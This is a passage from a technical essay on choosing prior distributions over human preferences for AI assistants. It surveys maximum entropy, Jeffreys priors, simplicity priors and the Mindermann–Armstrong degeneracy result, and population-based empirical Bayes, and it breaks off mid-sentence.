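The entropy of a density f relative to a measure μ stays the same under any change of description, because f and μ change together. But if the only constraint is that probabilities sum to one, entropy is highest when f is proportional to μ, so the prior just reproduces the measure someone chose. Maximizing entropy therefore can't settle which description an AI with no information about human preferences should spread its probability evenly over. Bertrand's paradox about drawing a chord of a circle at random raises the same difficulty.

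Jaynes proposed deriving the measure from symmetry, by finding the transformations that turn the problem into an equivalent one and requiring the measure to stay the same under all of them. This determines the measure completely in some problems but only narrows the choice in others.

If a machine has no idea of the size s of a utility difference, not even its order of magnitude, then multiplying every possible size by a constant c leaves its state of knowledge unchanged. Its prior density f must therefore satisfy f(s) = c·f(cs) for every c. The solution is f(s) ∝ 1/s, which gives the range from 1 to 10 the same weight as the range from 10 to 100. The total weight is infinite, so this prior is improper, meaning that it isn't a probability distribution. Enough evidence can turn it into a proper posterior, but before any evidence arrives, when the machine most needs a prior, it has no expected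 utility to act on. In *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), a chapter of his posthumous textbook, Jaynes called the translation of information into priors the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

### Is an even prior a cautious one?

Jon Williamson's *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism* (2010) bases a later defence on three norms. Degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability, fit the evidence (including known frequencies), and otherwise be as even as the evidence allows. The second norm answers the common complaint that this view makes a machine ignore what everyone knows, since an assistant with evidence that most people dislike high prices has to use it. Williamson supports the third norm by arguing that extreme beliefs tend to trigger risky actions, so a reasoner should hold them only when the evidence demands it.

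This describes only some of the machines in the previous section. An even distribution made Turner and colleagues' machine more careful with the crate. But the Lavaland robot was cautious because it used a different decision rule, planning for the worst case, and not because its beliefs were more even.

Richard Pettigrew defends indifference on grounds of accuracy, arguing that someone without evidence should adopt the probabilities whose worst possible inaccuracy is smallest. Babic's *A Theory of Epistemic Risk* shows that this argument depends on how errors are weighed. For a single proposition, Babic defines the risk-free probability as the one that leaves a person equally inaccurate whether the proposition is true or false. This probability is 0.5 if the two kinds of error count equally, and 0.42 in one of Babic's asymmetric examples. Babic proves that risk and a generalised form of entropy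 add up to a constant, so minimising one maximises the other. Each way of weighing errors therefore has its own entropy and its own least risky distribution, which gives a family of indifference principles instead of one. This matters for an assistant because wrongly believing that someone would welcome an action can be far worse than wrongly believing that they would refuse it. A designer who builds in this asymmetry has made a value judgement before arriving at any prior.

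### Jeffreys and reference priors

Harold Jeffreys found a rule in 1946 that gives the same answer however one describes the unknown quantity. It makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well the expected data can distinguish a value from its close neighbours.

Let p be the probability that a person picks option A over option B. The log-likelihood of one choice is ln p if they pick A and ln(1 − p) if they pick B, so its slope is 1/p or −1/(1 − p). The Fisher information is the average squared slope:

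I(p) = p·(1/p²) + (1 − p)·(1/(1 − p)²) = 1/(p(1 − p)).

The square root, normalised, is the Jeffreys prior:

f(p) = 1 / (π·√(p(1 − p))).

Statisticians call this the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. It is concentrated near 0 and 1, so the probability that p exceeds 0.9 is about 0.20, compared with 0.10 under a flat prior. The same method can be applied to the utility gap d between A and B, measured in the units of the noisily rational formula, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). The Fisher information for d is p(1 − p), and the resulting prior on d is equivalent to the Beta prior on p. The two priors agree under any change of variable, because the change multiplies the Fisher information by the square of the conversion rate, so its square root changes as a probability density should.

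Whelan lists this prior and two others for a single comparison. One is flat on p. The other, which goes back to J. B. S. Haldane, is flat on d and therefore improper. The table shows what each prior implies for a machine that watches someone choose between A and B and asks again until its estimate of p exceeds 0.9.

| Prior | Probability that p is above 0.9, before any choice | Estimate of p after one choice of A | Unanimous choices needed |
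|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on p | 0.10 | 0.67 | 9 |
| Jeffreys | 0.20 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Flat on the utility gap | undefined | 1 (as a limit) | 1 |

Each of the three has some claim to represent ignorance, yet the machine asks nine times under one and once under another.

Under Jeffreys's rule, the prior doesn't depend on how the preferences are described, but it does depend on the question the person is asked. Suppose that instead of choosing between A and B, the person will rate how much better A is than B, with a bell-shaped error of fixed size. Every gap is then equally easy to distinguish from its neighbours, so the rule gives the flat, improper prior on d. The prior changes because the machine plans to learn about the person in a different way, even though the person and their preferences are the same.

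With three or more options, the Jeffreys prior also depends on how many times the machine plans to compare each pair. Planning the same number of comparisons for every pair removes that freedom, but adding a third option can still change the predictions about the first two. In Whelan's example, the machine compares the first two options twice and never compares the third. The probability that both comparisons come out the same way is 0.75 under the Jeffreys prior for two options and about 0.78 under the prior for three.

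Reference priors, which José Bernardo introduced and developed with James Berger, generalise the idea by maximising the information that a long run of data is expected to add. For one well-behaved unknown they agree with Jeffreys's rule, but for several unknowns they depend on how the analyst ranks them by importance. Defenders such as Berger, whom Michael Goldstein has opposed, can reply that ignorance is always relative to an experiment. That is reasonable for a laboratory with a fixed protocol, but an assistant that chooses each question based on the last answer has no such protocol from which to compute the prior.

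### Symmetry requirements for comparisons

Whelan also shows how far symmetry goes in the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that developers use to train reward models on people's comparisons. Whelan's own interest is in rating sports teams from their results, where a prior that favoured one team would be unfair. Restated for options that a person compares, the four requirements are these:

- the prior stays the same if two options swap places;
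- it stays the same if winning and losing swap places, so that every preference reverses;
- it is a proper probability distribution;
- what it implies about some options stays the same when another option drops out of the model.

The last is important for an assistant because its list of options is never complete. Its prior about tea and coffee shouldn't depend on whether cocoa is on the list. The table gives Whelan's results for six priors. "Utility" here means the logarithm of an option's strength in the model.

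| Prior | Swapping options | Reversing preferences | Proper | Dropping an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on all utilities | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Maximum entropy, with a base measure flat on choice probabilities | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Jeffreys, with equal numbers of comparisons | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Dirichlet (strengths that sum to one) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Independent Gaussians on utilities | yes | yes | yes | yes |
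| Independent generalised logistic distributions on utilities | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The two general recipes, maximum entropy and Jeffreys's rule, both fail the last requirement. Two simpler families pass all four, but each has a free parameter that the requirements don't fix. For the Gaussians, it is the standard deviation σ. The probability that a person picks A over B more than 90% of the time is about 6% if σ is 1, 22% if σ is 2, and 44% if σ is 10. Symmetry therefore doesn't fix the width of the prior, which largely determined whether the robot in the off-switch game asked before acting.

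Setting η, the parameter of the logistic family, amounts to pretending that each option has already won η comparisons and lost η against an imaginary option of fixed strength. One rating system for college hockey uses half a win and half a loss, and Whelan mentions one of each as another obvious choice. Whelan and Gabriel Phelan propose estimating the parameters of both families from data, so the final choice rests on a different view of where priors come from.

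The first two requirements are also less compelling for preferences than for sport. A prior that meets them assigns the same probability to someone wanting their house burnt down as to them wanting it cleaned. A follower of Jaynes would answer that we have plenty of evidence about houses, so the symmetry doesn't hold. But then the evidence mostly determines the prior, and symmetry applies only to whatever the evidence leaves open.

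### Even priors over reward functions

For tasks with many steps, the standard example of an even prior comes from Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir put a prior on the reward of every state, treat the observed person as noisily rational, and compute a posterior. They appeal to maximum entropy to make the rewards of different states independent and identically distributed. Maximum entropy does favour independence, because if the distribution of each state's reward is fixed, the joint entropy is greatest when the rewards are independent.

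In "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning", Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir suggest that someone "completely agnostic" use a uniform distribution from −Rmax to Rmax for each state's reward, or an improper flat prior if Rmax is left unspecified. They don't present either as correct in general. If most states probably have little reward, they recommend a Gaussian or a Laplacian, which has a sharp peak at zero. For tasks with a few valuable goals, they recommend a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. They also prove that an earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, which states no prior, gives the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, provided the observed behaviour is optimal and completely known.

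The choice of Rmax, the bound on rewards, builds in an assumption about how consistent people are. Suppose a person makes a single choice between two states, with β = 1 and only the immediate reward at stake. If Rmax is 0.1, the machine is certain that the person picks the better state at most 55% of the time. If Rmax is 10, it expects that, for about 79% of pairs, the person picks the better state more than 90% of the time. A prior that is even over rewards can also be very uneven over the behaviour those rewards recommend, which is part of the wider problem of description.

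In Ramachandran and Amir's experiments, the uniform prior worked well even when the true rewards came from Gaussians. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method with this prior estimated the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's did. In a second test, on simulated adventure games, they tried an Ising prior, which links the rewards of neighbouring states. Whether the door is locked doesn't matter when the player picks up the treasure chest, for example, so two states that differ only in the door should have similar rewards. This prior did significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian ones. Defenders of maximum entropy could cite this result as support, since maximizing entropy with a fixed average reward and a fixed average product of neighbouring rewards gives the Ising form. But someone still has to decide that those two averages are the right constraints and supply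 their values.

### Entropy over behaviour

A better-known method has "maximum entropy" in its name but provides no prior over preferences. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They describe each path by a list of features f, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and look for a probability distribution over paths whose average features match those of the observed drivers. Many distributions do, so they take the one with the greatest entropy. The derivation is the same as for a utility with a known mean, and it gives

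P(path) ∝ exp(θ·f).

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" fits the reward weights θ by maximum likelihood. It applies maximum entropy to the distribution over paths, and its output is a single set of reward weights with no probabilities attached. An assistant that relied on this method alone would have no uncertainty about what the person wants, so it would have no basis for working out whether to ask.

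Textbooks blur this distinction. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) both introduce the method as a search for a distribution over reward functions, then derive a distribution over trajectories. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) more clearly describes the method as choosing among policies that match the expert's statistics "rather than estimating the reward directly".

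The method does supply a human model, but that model also depends on what one counts. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good paths connect two places, and two of them share their first stretch before forking. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of 1/3. The model that Ramachandran and Amir use, which applies the noisily rational formula at each junction, gives the separate path 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. On held-out taxi trips, the maximum-entropy model did slightly better, matching 78.8% of the distance driven against 77.3%. But if the map recorded the separate path as two parallel lanes, the maximum-entropy model would also give that route 1/2. This model also relies on a base measure. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that, for paths of equal length, the method is equivalent to staying as close as possible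 to a baseline policy that picks actions uniformly at random.

A prior over rewards can also enter such methods through a penalty added to the objective. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for sampling error in the feature averages adds a penalty on large weights, which acts like a Laplacian prior centred on zero. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that penalising departures from an explicit prior makes the objective resemble the Bayesian one. In both cases, maximising entropy over behaviour doesn't determine the prior over rewards.

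### The conflict with Bayes' rule

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued that maximum entropy is inconsistent with Bayesian updating. For example, suppose a feature's weight can only be −1, 0 or 1, so an ignorant assistant gives each a probability of 1/3. It is about to learn the average weight among travellers. If the average is 0.5, maximum entropy changes the probabilities to 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. If it is −0.5, they are the same in reverse order. A weight of zero becomes less probable for every average except zero, because its probability is 1/(1 + exp(λ) + exp(−λ)), which is largest when λ = 0.

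Someone who updates by Bayes' rule can't expect this. Their present probability for a hypothesis must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after learning, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The assistant can satisfy this condition only if it is already certain that the average will be zero, and nothing in its supposed ignorance justifies that certainty. In *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986), Teddy Seidenfeld proved that the two methods agree when the prior is uniform and the new information only rules possibilities out, but showed that the agreement doesn't extend to averages in general.

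Jaynes's defenders can reply that the assistant should use maximum entropy once, to set the prior, and Bayes' rule from then on. On this view, an average is a constraint on the distribution and not one of the three possibilities, so the assistant has no conditional probability for maximum entropy to contradict. But the average weight among travellers is an ordinary fact, and an assistant can assign probabilities to its possible values. If it treats travellers' weights as independent and uniform, and then learns that the average in a very large population is 0.5, Bayes' rule gives almost exactly the maximum-entropy answer for any one traveller. However, the same assumption makes it almost certain beforehand that the average will be close to zero, which is the certainty that Friedman and Shimony identified. An assistant that expects people to resemble one another would not make that assumption,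 and Bayes' rule would generally give it a different answer.

A more ambitious reply is that maximum entropy includes Bayes' rule as a special case. When a reasoner learns that an event has happened, Bayes' rule gives the distribution closest to the old one in relative entropy, among those that make the event certain. In *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant objects that a full Bayesian update is still very different from constrained optimisation, and asks why constrained optimisation should work when the two disagree.

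Williamson accepts the conflict and gives up Bayes' rule in those cases. In his view, the reasoner should recompute the most even distribution from all the evidence each time, using Bayes' rule only as a shortcut when it gives the same result. This is consistent, but an assistant that sometimes departs from Bayes' rule loses the guarantee of Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility, and could have a reason to avoid hearing what people want.

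## The view that simpler preferences deserve more probability

Symmetry and maximum entropy require a list of possibilities or a base measure, while a simplicity prior requires a programming language. It gives each utility function a probability that decreases with the length of the shortest program that computes it. This formalizes Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

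The length of that shortest program, in bits, is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, K(u). The prior is

P(u) ∝ 2^(−K(u)).

The 2 comes from imagining that someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit. Any particular n-bit program then has probability 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves it. If no complete program is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most one, and rescaling them to add up to exactly one gives a proper prior. Ray Solomonoff introduced this weighting in the 1960s to predict sequences of data, and others later applied it to utility functions. In the flight task, "prefer the cheaper flight" takes a short program. If adding "except on the second Tuesday of the month" takes 20 more bits, that version starts out about a million times less probable.

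The main attraction is that every utility function a computer can calculate gets some probability, so the machine can't exclude the true one by leaving a feature off its list, as the robot in Milli and colleagues' simulations did. Nobody has to list the possible outcomes either, because a program can take any description of the world as its input. The penalty for complexity is also finite. If the true utility function is 40 bits longer than a rival, evidence that favours it by 2^40 to 1 makes the two equally probable. In the two-flight example, each cheap choice favours the thrifty hypothesis by about 3.3 to 1, so 24 cheap choices in a row would overcome that penalty.

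This view only requires treating the shorter of two accounts of a person as more probable when both fit the evidence equally well. Someone can hold it and still agree with Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, who have argued that human values are very complex.

### Finding preferences in a physical system

*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) applies the idea to a world whose agents aren't labelled. Preference utilitarianism holds that one should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, which requires knowing who has preferences and what they are. Oesterheld's world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change state by a fixed rule. Any pattern of cells, or structure, might have preferences. To infer the preferences of a structure s, Oesterheld applies Bayes' rule with s as the evidence. The likelihood P(s | u) is the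 probability that an approximately rational agent would choose s if it wanted to maximise the utility function u. Oesterheld suggests using Solomonoff's prior for P(u).

The likelihood favours goals that few structures would serve. Suppose that 1,000 structures serve goal A equally well, only ten serve goal B, and s is in both groups. An agent with goal A would have picked s with probability 1/1,000, and an agent with goal B with probability 1/10. This favours B by 100 to 1, so B is more probable unless its description is at least 7 bits longer than A's. The same reasoning explains why we don't say that an animal wants to increase entropy. It does increase entropy, but so would almost anything in its place. The likelihood alone would also favour a goal so closely tailored to one structure that nothing else could serve it, but the prior gives such a goal a low probability because it takes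 a long program to describe.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, starts from an agent's program. This avoids having to guess what a person would do in situations that nobody has observed, because the program determines that. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, measure how intelligently a program pursues a goal by how rarely a randomly drawn policy (a rule for acting in every situation) would do at least as well. Kosoy's proposal for inferring a utility function U from a program G combines this measure with a simplicity prior:

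P(U | G) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well as G, by the standard of U).

Suppose describing an agent's policy takes 200 bits, and the random policies also come from a simplicity prior. The table uses invented numbers to compare four accounts of what the agent wants.

| Candidate utility function | Length in bits | Probability that a random policy does as well | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
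| The agent's real goal | 80 | 2^(−120) | 2^40 |
| 1 for acting exactly as this agent does, otherwise 0 | about 200 | about 2^(−200) | about 1 |
| 0 whatever happens | a few | 1 | a little below 1 |
| The reverse of the real goal | about 80 | about 1 | about 2^(−80) |

The real goal scores higher because the rarity of the agent's success, measured in bits, exceeds the length of the goal's description. The second row shows why the random policies also need a simplicity prior. If they were uniformly random sequences of actions, the probability of matching the agent exactly would shrink with each additional action, while the contrived function's description would stay at 200 bits. Over a long enough life, the contrived function would then score higher than any real goal.

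*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) proposes a plan for safe AI based on this kind of inference. The AI would infer its user's utility function from the user's program, then pursue it better than the user can. Kosoy acknowledges that the inference is presumably exact only for an ideal agent, whom nobody could help to do better, and that for anyone else its errors might cancel the benefit. Kosoy also conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function nearly uniquely, but later marked the conjecture as false as stated and left open whether other versions might hold.

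The formula also favours simple stand-ins for what people value. If someone's actions promote a certain chemical state in people's brains about as effectively as they promote happiness in a fuller sense, the chemical goal is probably shorter to specify and therefore more probable under the formula.

### The choice of programming language

K(u) depends on the language the programs are written in. With an interpreter, any general-purpose language can run programs written in another, so switching languages changes K(u) by at most the length of an interpreter. This result, the invariance theorem, is the usual reason for treating Kolmogorov complexity as objective.

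However, small differences in description length can change what a machine does. Suppose one language needs 30 bits to describe either the thrifty traveller or the hurried one. Another has a built-in function for journey times, so it needs only 20 bits for the hurried traveller. This 10-bit difference changes the odds from even to 1,024 to 1 in favour of the hurried traveller. With the first language, the assistant starts by recommending the cheap flight. With the second, it recommends the direct flight until the traveller has chosen the cheap one six times in a row. An interpreter one kilobyte long would allow differences of up to 8,000 bits.

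The standard defence is that the difference is fixed, so enough evidence will outweigh it. This works if the hypotheses predict different behaviour and the machine can recover from its early mistakes. Kosoy accepts that the choice of language matters, though perhaps not critically, when some mistakes are irreversible. Oesterheld calls the prior "ultimately subjective" and offers Solomonoff's as a natural but optional choice. No program can calculate K(u) for every u, so a real machine would need an approximation, which someone would also have to choose.

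### Planners and rewards

Oesterheld and Kosoy both assume that an agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong studied what happens when a machine must also learn how good the agent is at this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π and so contains all of the person's skills, biases and blind spots. The machine can observe only the policy, π = p(R). Assuming that people are noisily rational amounts to choosing a planner in advance.

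Mindermann and Armstrong give the machine the best possible evidence, complete knowledge of the policy. Every reward function still remains possible, since for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood of the policy is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p)·P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners, so it is undefined until someone supplies a prior over planners. The potential loss is large. Drawing on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Mindermann and Armstrong point out that whatever the machine does, under some reward function its shortfall from the best achievable reward is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

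Machine learning has many such "no free lunch" results, and the usual remedy is to favour simple hypotheses. Here that would mean a simplicity prior over pairs (p, R). But some very simple pairs are absurd. For example, most people would say that a traveller who keeps booking tight connections and missing the second flight wants to arrive and underestimates how long it takes to change planes. Three other pairs fit the same behaviour perfectly.

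| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the traveller does, otherwise 0 | Fully rational, and wants to miss the flights |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the traveller does, otherwise 0 | Fully anti-rational, and always does the worst thing |
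| Produces this policy for any reward function | 0 for everything | Has no preferences |

Mindermann and Armstrong call these pairs degenerate, and prove that they are among the simplest that fit. The proof has two steps. Anyone with a program for a pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour can get the policy by running p on R, which takes very little extra code. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than any pair that fits. And anyone with a program for the policy can turn it into each degenerate pair by adding a few lines, such as "give 1 if the action matches the policy, otherwise 0". Together, these steps give

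K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair (p, R) that fits, including the true one. The constant c covers the extra code.

An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that counting running time as well as length does not exclude the fully rational pair, provided that the planner can read the reward function's code. The original planner has to run the traveller's whole policy once for each available action, but a slightly longer one can detect that the code just wraps a policy, and run that policy once. The pair with no preferences doesn't need this change. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, doesn't help either, because in each degenerate pair one of the two is trivial. Requiring them to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that uses one degenerate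 pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

### What the constant hides

The theorem puts each degenerate pair within c bits of the simplest pair, but a gap of c bits is a factor of 2^c in probability. If c is 10, the true pair could be 1,024 times as probable as each degenerate one. If c is 100, the factor could be about 10^30. The theorem therefore shows that the degenerate pairs are about as probable as the simplest pair only if c is a few bits at most. Mindermann and Armstrong call a language reasonable if its c is intuitively low enough, and they note that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. They also point out that one could design a language in which the true pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long.

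A related result is harder to avoid. If (p, R) fits a person's behaviour, then so does (−p, −R), in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans in exactly the wrong way. The two pairs differ only by two minus signs, so their complexities differ by at most c, however complex the person is. Armstrong points out in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that no observation can change the odds between them, because both predict the same behaviour.

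How much harm this does depends on a difference of a few bits in length. Suppose the machine considers only these two pairs and acts on the average of their reward functions, weighted by probability. If the reversed pair is one bit longer, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3 and the average is R/3, which ranks every option just as R does, so the machine serves the person as well as if it were certain. If the two pairs are equally long, the average is zero and the machine has no reason to do anything. If the reversed pair is one bit shorter, the machine works against the person. In most languages the minus signs probably do add length, so the machine would probably serve the person, but because of how the language writes negation rather than anything the machine had learned about people.

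### Could the true pair be the simplest?

The degenerate pairs will mislead the machine only if the true pair is much more complex than they are. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it is, and give three arguments.

The true pair contains detailed information about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner has to reproduce such differences and classify them as mistakes. Under each degenerate pair, the person is always equally mistaken or always equally right. People also disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures, and even with their own earlier answers, so choosing one account seems to require information that isn't in the behaviour. Nobody has found a simple way to derive the true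 pair from behaviour, although people have studied human rationality for thousands of years.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepts the theorem but not these arguments. He points out that the true pair might be the simplest way to generate the person's behaviour. The shortest program for the policy would then be the true planner applied to the true reward function. Each degenerate pair would contain that program plus a few more lines, so a search for the simplest pair would find the true one. The true pair is complex, but so is human behaviour, and only the difference in complexity matters. It also does not matter that the pair contains information the policy lacks, because the same is true of any way of generating the policy.

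Kokotajlo also thinks that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and this split also has degenerate versions. The laws could list everything that ever happens, with no initial conditions, or the initial conditions could contain the whole list, with laws that do nothing. Physicists haven't found a complete set of laws either, but few people conclude that Occam's razor fails in physics.

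Armstrong replies that physicists are trying to predict what happens, which corresponds to learning the person's policy, and Occam's razor is good enough for that. Physicists with unlimited data and computing power would have finished their work, whereas a machine in the same position would still have to divide the policy into planner and reward. Kokotajlo answers that physicists need their split too, to say what would have happened under other conditions. Armstrong also argues that the true planner-reward pair generates both the policy and a long list of which actions are mistakes, so the pair must be more complex than the policy unless the list can be derived from the policy in some simple way. Kokotajlo objects that this assumes the point in dispute, and Armstrong answers that the failure to find a simple derivation is evidence that none exists.

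Kokotajlo is right that the conjecture remains unproved, and the theorem alone doesn't show that a simplicity prior would choose a degenerate pair. But his alternative works only if human behaviour comes from something that divides neatly into a goal and a method of pursuing it, and brains may not work like that. The shortest program for a person's behaviour could be a simulation of neurons in which no part is the reward function, so the division would have to be added to the program. Kokotajlo himself suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient, partly for this reason. He expects better theories of the mind to have many components, and he expects people to disagree about which ones a machine should respect as values and which it should improve on as reasoning.

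### Adding an assumption about rationality

Armstrong concedes that two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but he expects others almost as bad to take their place. He thinks that anyone who excluded them all would in effect have specified the true pair by hand. Mindermann and Armstrong are more hopeful in their paper, and propose looking for a small set of "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. No amount of observation can supply these assumptions.

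Kosoy disagrees with them about whether behaviour can reveal a utility function, and Kosoy's formula does pick out the real goal in the earlier table. It does so by dividing by the probability that a random policy would do as well, which favours goals that the agent achieves. Someone who believed the agent to be anti-rational could instead divide by the probability that a random policy would do as badly. With the same simplicity prior, the reverse of the real goal would then get the weight of 2^40. The formula therefore relies on a normative assumption that agents tend to succeed, and Oesterheld's likelihood contains much the same one. The assumption is sensible for most of what people do, but it is least reliable when they make the same mistake every time, as the traveller does, because a simple goal that the mistake happens to serve can then get more weight than the true one.

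Another possible source of assumptions is the way a person reaches a decision. In an example from Mindermann and Armstrong, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, and calls instead of folding. She might want to win money, or she might want to lose to Bob to flatter him. If her decision program estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates them from Bob's confident manner and calls when they are below one half, she seems to want Bob to win. The action is the same in both cases, so only the program distinguishes them. Using the program this way requires knowing that a variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. A human brain has no labels, so someone would have to work out what its parts represent.

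A simplicity prior can therefore rank reward functions once someone has chosen a human model and a language, but it can't replace the human model. People seem to infer each other's preferences every day, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and weren't learned from observation.

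## The view that the prior should be estimated from data about people

On the third view, the prior for a new user should be the distribution of preferences among other people. Developers already know a good deal about those preferences. Most travellers dislike high prices, most homeowners would rather have their house cleaned than damaged, and a company with a million users has records of what they chose. Priors that spread probability evenly and priors that favour simple values both leave out such facts until somebody adds them.

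*Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller 2013, written in 2000) uses a medical case to argue for estimating the prior from data about people. Women deciding on a prenatal test faced 66 possible outcomes, which combined the kind of test, the condition of the fetus, the possible loss of the pregnancy and other matters. Interviewers could obtain utilities for about ten outcomes an hour, and inconsistent answers became much more common after the first few. Traditional decision analysis started afresh with each patient, however many others had answered the same questions. Chajewska and Koller instead treated each person's utilities as a draw from a distribution across the population.

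The assistance game assumes that a person's values are drawn at random from a distribution. This isn't true of a single human, but it is roughly true of a company's next user, whose values are drawn from the distribution across its users. If the company knew that distribution and had the right model of human behavior, no other prior would serve its users better on average. In the off-switch game, market research supplied this prior. Unlike symmetry and simplicity, this view therefore provides a standard by which a prior can be wrong.

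### Empirical and hierarchical Bayes

Suppose an assistant often has to choose between a short and a long answer, and let q be the probability that a particular user prefers the short one. Users differ, so q has a distribution across them. A convenient choice is the Beta(a, b) distribution, which acts as if the assistant had already seen the user choose a short answers and b long ones. After s short and l long choices, the estimate of q is

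(a + s) / (a + b + s + l).

The flat prior is Beta(1, 1). Empirical Bayes, which goes back to a 1955 paper by Herbert Robbins, gets a and b from other users instead. If earlier users made enough choices to reveal their own values of q, with mean m and variance v, the matching Beta distribution has

a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1, with a = m(a + b).

A mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.138 give Beta(7, 3). If the standard deviation were 0.05, a + b would be 83 rather than 10. A new user who picks two short answers and three long ones would lower the estimate to 0.60 under the first prior but only to 0.68 under the second, because users who closely resemble one another are good evidence about the next one. The data therefore determine the width of the prior, which the symmetry requirements left open.

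An early statement for machines that learn from behaviour is Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*. They contrast two ways of learning the population distribution, φ. Empirical Bayes settles on a single φ, such as the one that makes the earlier data most probable. Hierarchical Bayes puts a prior on φ itself, called a hyperprior, and updates it on the data D. The prior for a new user with reward parameter θ is then an average over the remaining possibilities:

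P(θ | D) = ∫ P(θ | φ)·P(φ | D) dφ.

The two methods give nearly the same prior when there are a million earlier users. With only five, the hierarchical prior is usually wider, because it allows for the chance that those five were unusual.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested a hierarchical model on simulated demonstrators who each had a different reward function. The model found better policies from one 50-step demonstration per demonstrator than a "flat" model that assumed a single shared reward function. Its advantage grew with the number of demonstrators, while the flat model slowly got worse. The simulated rewards came from a hierarchical distribution, so the test measures the method's advantage when its main assumption holds.

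The researchers also say that they choose the hyperprior themselves. An alternative model in the same paper starts from how close to optimal the demonstrator is, but it needs an "arbitrary measure" on reward functions, much like the base measure that maximum entropy requires. Hierarchical Bayes thus replaces the choice of a prior with the choice of a hyperprior. This still helps, because data from every user bear on the hyperprior, while only one person's data bear on an ordinary prior.

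### A prior made of houses

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant applies the idea on a much larger scale. The houses in its prior come from CraftAssist, an earlier study whose participants were free to build any house. A uniform prior over the more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals would be useless, because nearly all of them are random heaps of blocks in which one block doesn't help predict the next. Houses have walls and roofs, so the assistant can infer much of the goal from a few blocks.

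No computer could list so many goals with their probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, AssistanceZero, instead trains a neural network to predict which type of block belongs in each position, given everything the two players have done so far. The network also predicts the human's next action, and a search procedure uses both predictions to plan. The network's predictions about the blocks before anyone has acted serve as the prior, and its later ones serve as approximate posteriors.

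Working with a simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house. Two assistants trained by imitation, one analogous to today's pretraining and the other to fine-tuning, built 2% and 3%. Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants. On a 5-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7, and an expert human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, it would remove several more.

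These results show how useful a prior can be when it matches a person's goals. The researchers assigned each participant a house from the same collection that supplied the training goals, so the study didn't test what happens when someone wants to build something else, such as a bridge.

Data also improved the model of how people act. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people, four of them experienced Minecraft players, in 18 building sessions. Models that imitated the recordings predicted people's actions far better than models of a near-optimal builder, and assistants trained with the near-optimal models performed worst. The recordings were enough to train a useful assistant, but five people are a narrow sample of human behavior.

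### Language models as priors

For most tasks nobody has a collection of goals. A pretrained language model, however, has learned from an enormous amount of what people write, including what they ask for and complain about. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the standard form of feedback training can be read as updating such a model. The training looks for a model π that maximises

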